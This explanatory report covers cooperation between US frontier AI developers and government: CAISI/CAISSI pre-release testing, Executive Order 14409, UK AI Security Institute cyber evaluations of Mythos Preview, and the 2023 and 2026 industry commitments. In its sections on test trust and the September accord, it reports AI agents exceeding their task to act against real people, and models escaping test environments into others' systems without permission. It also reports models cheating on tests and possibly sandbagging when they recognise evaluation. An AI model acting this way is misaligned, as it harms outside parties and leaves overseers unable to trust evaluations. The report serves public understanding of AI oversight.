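# Cooperation between AI developers and government on security and technological competitiveness

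## What does cooperation between AI developers and government mean?

Cooperation between AI developers and government means that the companies building the most capable AI models let public authorities test those models, exchange security findings with them, and take their advice on who should get a new model first. In the United States, it rests mostly on promises and signed agreements, and no federal law requires companies to take part. The Trump administration chose this approach deliberately. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, President Trump credits the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. (An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a law passed by Congress.) *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order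 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The models at issue are frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an essay from a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration's policy, gives the usual definition: general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when competitors surpass it, which makes it hard for lawmakers to specify in advance which models a rule covers. The essay lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

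A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can publish the weights, which is called an open-weight release and cannot be undone. Or it can keep them on its own computers and sell access to the model, which lets it add safeguards that use training, filters and monitoring to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Most cooperation between American companies and their government concerns these closed models.

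### Why each side needs the other

Officials want to examine models before developers release them, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The case for early access is clearest in cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. If the owners of banks, power grids and government networks get it a few weeks early, they can repair some of the flaws before criminals look for them. This is the reason for having trusted partners, organisations that receive a model before the general public does, or instead of it. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic's Mythos, a cyber-capable model announced in April 2026, led to Executive Order 14409 two months later.

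A software update can't fix the threat from a pathogen, so early tests for biological weapons risks check whether the model has dangerous knowledge and whether its safeguards hold, while the company can still change them. Nuclear weapons knowledge is harder to test for because American law treats weapon-design information as secret from the moment it is created, even in private hands. A company can therefore hardly check for itself whether its model has the physics right, and needs help from someone with a security clearance. The Department of Energy, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, has such people, and in July 2024 the White House reported that the department was using its own testbeds to evaluate the safety and security of AI models.

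The US government also tests Chinese models, and it needs no permission to do so when the weights are public. For example, NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But officials can learn little about the size of a lead from these tests unless they can also test the best American models, including unreleased ones. They also worry about losing a lead through theft of model weights or through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one and so acquires some of its abilities. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector" and of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

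The government cannot do much of this alone. Companies have the models, most of the people who understand them, and the computers to run them on. Even a well-staffed agency would need a company's help to test a closed model properly, because the most informative test uses a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and only the developer can supply that version. Developers frequently do so, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

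In return, the government can offer secret intelligence, legal powers and money. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights, and weapons scientists know which answers would help someone build a bomb. Prosecutors can charge thieves. Federal departments also buy AI services, including for classified networks, where the government is the only customer. The legal powers can also hurt developers, because the government can use them to stop an American company from offering a model as well as to block a rival's access to it.

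### The main bodies and their names

Most American testing goes through a small centre in the Commerce Department that has had three names in three years. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* pointed out that the new name dropped the word "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said he wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it the job, unusual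 for a testing body, of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The second change had little to do with testing. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer that the agency has since revised, gives the order's number as 14434. The White House said the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, a range broad enough to include spam filters.

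NIST edited its general page on the subject, now headed "Super intelligence", the next day. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The renaming therefore very probably happened in the fortnight after the order, and the order is the obvious cause. The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* support this, since they repeat Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order cannot explain why "Innovation" now comes before "Standards" in the name. Anyone searching for the centre's work has to try both names, since its older reports still carry the old one.

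The centre's position has changed more than its duties. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials were to move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described an informal reporting line to the White House. It said that the centre had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics in the story feared that politics would influence the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The story also said that the centre no longer publishes its research. That is too sweeping if it means all of it, because NIST lists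 new guidance under the CAISSI name, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. Congress had asked in August about a narrower issue, the sudden absence of public reports on how safely particular systems performed.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, it also decides which frontier models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to be designated covered frontier models. Roughly, the NSA handles classified work and CAISSI handles unclassified work, since CAISSI's duties include "unclassified evaluations", though its May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

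Britain's equivalent of CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it began in 2023 with "Safety" in its name. Ministers changed the word to "Security" in 2025 to emphasise crime and national security over questions such as bias. The two centres have run tests together, including before the American one took its current name.

### From pledge to licence

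"Cooperation" covers arrangements that differ considerably in the consequences for a company that refuses. They range from voluntary commitments that the company can abandon to permission that it must have.

The loosest form of cooperation is the public pledge. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken, though a regulator may sometimes treat breaking it as the separate offence of deceiving consumers. Companies sign for several reasons, including regulatory threat, which is the chance, as they see it, that a binding rule (a legal duty that some body can enforce) will follow if they do nothing. The standard worry about pledges is free riding, where a company benefits from others' restraint,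 for example through public trust or the absence of a new law, without showing restraint itself.

A signed testing agreement is a more definite form of cooperation because it names the parties and the work. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. A company can still decline to sign, in which case it mainly gives up the government's expertise and goodwill.

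Refusing the government's wishes starts to cost developers money when those wishes become conditions of a contract. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas". Developers that do not want federal customers can ignore this rule. The government can also make security testing a condition of a contract, and CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI.

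The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, so they must satisfy the regulator in some other way.

Licensing is at the strict end of the range, since a company needs a licence before it may sell its product. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer must have the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it sells a new medicine. No American law requires such approval for an AI model, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

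However, an arrangement's wording does not settle where it belongs on this scale. Ten days after signing that disclaimer, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 from general release because the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that companies need official approval to release a model although no law requires it. Its evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is circumstantial, since OpenAI mentioned only a request, but a request is harder to refuse when another company has just displeased the government and had its models forced off the market.

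### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump held opposite views of regulation, but both ended up relying on voluntary arrangements. Trump counts the removal of Biden's AI policies among his achievements. The main policy was Executive Order 14110, dated 30 October 2023 in the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Yet by May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in Trump's own approach, from speed without guardrails towards testing before release.

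- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House; eight more follow in September.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce their AI Safety Institutes.
- 29 August 2024: The US institute announces its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes Executive Order 14110.
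- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- July 2025: Trump releases his AI Action Plan; the EU's code of practice appears.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and its hacking abilities.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
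- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its framework for covered frontier models but does not publish it.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14434, and technology companies sign a separate voluntary accord.
- Week ending 6 December 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders calls on Congress to pause advanced AI.

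This record raises three questions. How does cooperation work in practice, both in testing models and in deciding who gets them? Does it help a country stay ahead of its rivals, as its supporters in government and industry say? Can it replace law, or does it work only while companies expect a law if it fails?

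## How do governments test AI models before release?

A government test of an unreleased American model starts with a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what two parties intend to do for each other. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two on 29 August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so a company could stop sending models without breaking the law.

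Trump's Commerce Department kept these agreements but revised them. In May 2026, when CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs". The wording of the 2024 and 2026 announcements suggests a change of emphasis. In 2024 the institute offered feedback on "potential safety improvements", while in 2026 NIST wrote of "voluntary product improvements" and said the testing would also keep the government informed about "the state of international AI competition". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models still unreleased.

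The published terms of the testing agreements don't let CAISI block or delay a model's release, or order the company to fix it. If CAISI finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, it can tell the company and other agencies. The government does have other ways to stop a model, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used on Anthropic in June 2026, but the department's authority to use them doesn't come from the testing agreements.

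### From access to report

The Commerce Department did not disclose the details of the agreements. The fullest public description is a slide that NIST (2026) showed to its advisory committee in March. A memorandum gives CAISI privileged access to models and lets CAISI and the company share results confidentially so that the company can improve its safeguards. The company also waives its terms of service, which a tester would otherwise violate by trying to trick a model into helping with an attack.

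CAISI does not need a copy of a model to test it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model that also covers several American ones, CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, much as a paying customer would. It downloaded the Chinese models, whose weights are public, and ran them on servers it rented.

Unlike customers, CAISI can test models with some of their safeguards turned off. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also add separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. CAISI tested the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the filters, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model could have done. The trained refusals stayed in place, so the scores may understate what a thief could do with stolen weights, since people who hold a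 model's weights can remove its refusals too. To test the safeguards themselves, CAISI uses the public version of the model, with the filters on.

For many dangers CAISI lacks the expertise to judge an answer, and it borrows experts from elsewhere in government. It does this through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members of November 2024. They were the Pentagon, with the NSA; the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Some of this work has to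 happen in classified settings, which the 2026 agreements allow. (The NSA's classified benchmarks for covered frontier models are a separate exercise.)

A test is a set of tasks with a scoring rule and a limit on effort, usually a maximum number of messages or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). A raw score is hard to interpret alone, so testers compare it with the time a skilled person would need or with earlier models' scores on the same tasks.

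CAISI then gives the results to the developer in confidence, and the developer decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, hold the model back, or release it unchanged. The developer can't keep the results from the rest of the government, though, because one of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to other national security agencies.

### How Britain's arrangements differ

Britain's tests are voluntary too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on goodwill and on agreements such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as extending an existing partnership. The institute publishes detailed results on American models, whereas CAISI's full 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover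 Chinese ones. CAISI ran both evaluations on Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

The British institute relies on developers' goodwill, which can run out. In September 2026 Kelly, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute had also struggled to get access in its early days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri rate its work highly but describe its whole way of operating as under threat. CAISI has no more legal power to demand a model than the British institute has, but refusing CAISI is probably riskier for a developer because the US government buys its products and can restrict their export.

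The two institutes have been partners since April 2024, when they signed an agreement that let them start testing models together immediately, according to MeriTalk. That year's joint tests are now mostly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. The British institute says the best models available in early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

### What the published tests found

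The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is the best public example of a government test of a model that was not on general sale. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results the same month. The institute began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". On the harder exercises, it ran each model five times on average, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

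Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. The institute therefore also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, which is also from Anthropic.

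Three successes in ten attempts could plausibly reflect a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so a test this small is a poor way to rank models of similar ability. It is a better guide to danger, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker who made five attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that any earlier failures went unnoticed.

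The institute disclosed that its simulated network had no defenders and little defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

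A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that forecast too.

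CAISI's reports on Chinese models came after release, but they show its methods in more detail than anything it has published on unreleased ones. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To turn the results into one number, it borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The theory gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance that the model solves the task to be

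p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, defined so that a model solves a task half the time when the two are equal. It finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. Among older American models, GPT-5 had the score closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GPT-5 had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese model eight months behind.

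That figure averages very different results. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and not far behind in science, but it scored 46% on abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and other weights would have produced a different lag. CAISI also found that the Chinese model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% below to 41% above that of GPT-5.4 mini.

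The GLM-5.2 report, dated 8 July 2026, is the more useful of the two on American models because its appendix gives scores for Mythos Preview. The table shows some of these scores as percentages. ExploitBench measures how powerful an attack a model can build, within 300 messages, from each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI reports results on a "Diamond" version of CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

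| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 | no result |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 95.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 |

The mathematics test no longer distinguishes between the models. In the hacking tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead at building attacks, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the capture-the-flag challenges, by a margin close to the statistical error. A government that relied on only one of these tests might misjudge which model needed more care.

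CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI added that its safeguard tests show only how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting it, and that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

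In both reports, CAISI disagreed with the developer. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, and Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps secret so that developers can't train on it. CAISI chose the benchmarks for DeepSeek before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of the company's own scores to check its set-up. These steps reduce the risk that its orders to promote American technology biased its findings against Chinese models. The British institute, which has no such orders, estimated that the two Chinese models were four to seven months behind in hacking, which fits CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2. Secret tests chosen in advance are a useful check on developers' claims, and they should be used publicly on American models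 too.

### What developers changed

The clearest evidence that testing improves models comes from NIST (2025), which reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with the British institute. Both companies described the changes on their blogs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations.

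All of this comes from the testers, the companies or people who admire the institute, but there is little reason to doubt it. A company gains from a free search for flaws by people with unusual skills, and fixing a flaw before launch costs less than fixing it after an attack, so both sides want these repairs made. Their interests may conflict when a finding would cost the company money, such as a danger it could remove only by delaying a launch. NIST mentions no such delay in its announcements, so the record of repairs is weak evidence of what a developer would do in that case.

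### How far to trust the results

These tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The British institute's attack simulations stopped at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview kept improving up to that limit. Testers with more time or money would probably have seen it do more. A short testing period can also understate a model's abilities, because people need time to find the prompts and tools that bring them out. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer largely controls how early testers get the model. The model may also change after testing. A new version of Mythos Preview made the finding about Cooling Tower out of date a month later.

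Models can also distort the results. A model that recognises a test might refuse a request it would accept from a customer, or perform below its ability. The published reports on Mythos Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 describe no check for this. CAISI has studied the opposite problem, in which a model cheats to raise its score. In a write-up NIST dates to December, it described how models cheat on tests of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and how it used AI tools to search the transcripts for cheating. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and hiding an ability makes it look safer, so testers can't correct for both by adjusting scores in one direction.

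Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a few runs. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Most testing then resumed. The episode reflects well on the institute's openness, but it also shows a dilemma in designing tests, because those that more closely resemble a real attack reveal more but can also do more damage if something goes wrong.

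CAISI has fewer people and less money for such problems, and it has lost several leaders. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. An Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November mentions other departures. By August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That suggests the company values the tests, though a developer may also prefer a friendly tester without veto power to a regulator that has it.

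Outsiders can't easily check the work, because so few of CAISI's evaluations are public. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since a full account of how a tester defeated a safeguard would help criminals, and companies would share less if every flaw became news. But neither reason explains why CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores in a report about a Chinese model but no report on Mythos Preview itself. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and set national standards.

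The secrecy makes the centre's independence more important, since the public has to take its word. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press about the informal reporting line to the White House and said that the request was recent. The critics are particularly worried that officials might tone down findings to suit the technology industry. The White House seems to have been involved before the request. According to a report in The Information, which Reuters summarised in October, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

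Neither news story describes anyone changing a result because of closer ties to the White House, and the ties alone do not prove that it happened. CAISI was never independent of politics, since it belonged to a department whose secretary had told it to resist foreign regulation of American companies. The British institute also answers to ministers, but it has published detailed accounts of what an American company's model could do and of an accident in its own testing. Outsiders can judge the institute by these accounts, but they have much less to judge CAISI by because it has been silent since the summer.

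The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". An official's earlier complaint about coordination with the Commerce Department could plausibly explain the decision to move the centre's leaders closer to the White House, but not why the reports stopped.

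## What have AI companies agreed with the White House?

Each of CAISI's testing agreements covers a single company, but the leading developers have also made promises to the president as a group. The relevant documents are a set of eight commitments from 2023, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, and an accord from September 2026. Although the order is not an agreement, it directed federal agencies to work out a voluntary framework with developers, and companies have agreed to that framework.

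| | Commitments of 2023 | Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Sixteen companies, by their own promise | Federal agencies; companies only if they take part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by their own promise |
| What is promised | Eight measures, including outside testing, protection of weights and public reports | Government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them; joint choice of those partners | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee |
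| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The NSA decides which models are covered; nobody has the job of checking on companies | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board |
| What follows a breach | No set penalty | No penalty in the order, but agencies keep their other legal powers | No set penalty |
| What is public | The text and the companies' reports on their models | The order, but not the benchmarks or, as of early November, the framework | The text, but not necessarily any audit result |

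### The eight commitments of 2023

President Biden announced the first document in July 2023 with the leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His White House presented the commitments as serving three principles, which Common Dreams quoted as "safety, security, and trust". The companies promised to:

1. test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking;
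2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves, including their own staff;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
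7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as whether a company publishes a report with a new model. Others are so loose that a company could hardly break them, and the last is close to what AI companies already say in their advertising. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023, so the companies had not promised any tests or reports for GPT-4.

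Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the commitments but found them vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Common Dreams that such promises "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Researchers later scored the companies on how well they had kept the commitments, and the results were uneven.

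The commitments last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and Congress has passed none. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI didn't end them, because they were never part of that order. They therefore still stand, at least nominally. But the expiry clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company that wanted to abandon its commitments could argue that the EU's AI Act had already released it.

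### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for that draft on 21 May but cancelled it abruptly, reportedly after Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected to the review of models.

Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. Only section 3 deals with the release of frontier models. Its first clause requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model is designated a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

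Only cyber capability determines whether a model is covered, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be, however dangerous it was. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer cannot work out whether its next model will cross the threshold. The secrecy has a decent justification, since foreign agencies could learn from a published threshold which attacks worry the NSA. The White House text lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it contains no procedure for appealing against a designation.

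The second clause describes the framework's three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

In the middle part, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", not before public release, as news reports have often said. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses the whole period, the other trusted partners, perhaps banks and power companies, get it on 31 March. The public gets it when the partner stage ends, and the order sets no limit on how long that stage lasts, so the delay to a public launch could be much longer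 than 30 days. It could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer might offer only a week. The order doesn't explain what happens if a developer wants to skip the partner stage.

Access comes with conditions that protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of disloyal insiders. But the order's closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce against the government. If a developer's secrets leaked from a federal office, the developer could sue only under another law or a separate contract.

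The vaguest part of the arrangement is how partners are chosen. Developers "collaborate" with the government on the selection, but there is no rule for settling disagreements. A developer would presumably prefer its big customers, while the government might want a rural hospital or a community bank, both of which the order mentions as possible users of covered models. In theory the developer has the last word, because it owns the model and the arrangement is voluntary.

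The third clause, which disclaims any licensing requirement, only stops agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. It leaves their powers under other laws intact, and the closing provisions expressly preserve them. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order, whether or not the result counts as licensing.

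### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. The administration reportedly finished it in early August. Reports name Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, so those four presumably know what is in it. The reports do not name Microsoft or xAI, which both have testing agreements with CAISI.

Outsiders have not seen it. In early November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

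Secrecy makes sense for classified benchmarks, but it is hard to see why the other terms need it. The missing terms probably include how long the partner stage lasts, who decides when the two sides disagree about a partner, and what the government does if it finds something alarming on day 29. A smaller developer approaching the frontier would need to know these things to plan a launch, and outsiders need the text to judge whether the framework is as voluntary as the order requires.

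### What the September accord contains

The third document followed embarrassing disclosures by AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

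Eight days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord's text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". More than 30 people sat at the table, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Microsoft did not sign, although it builds its own models and had signed the 2023 commitments. xAI was the only one of the six companies that had not made those earlier commitments.

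The document is under 400 words long and sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the operative wording.

In the first layer, companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers want) during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This second promise is the most demanding in the accord because it concerns a result and not just a process. A company breaks it if its model breaks into someone else's network, even by accident. The monitoring promise is much weaker because it doesn't require a company to stop training or hold back a release, however dangerous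 the model is.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and gets problems fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks the same thing.

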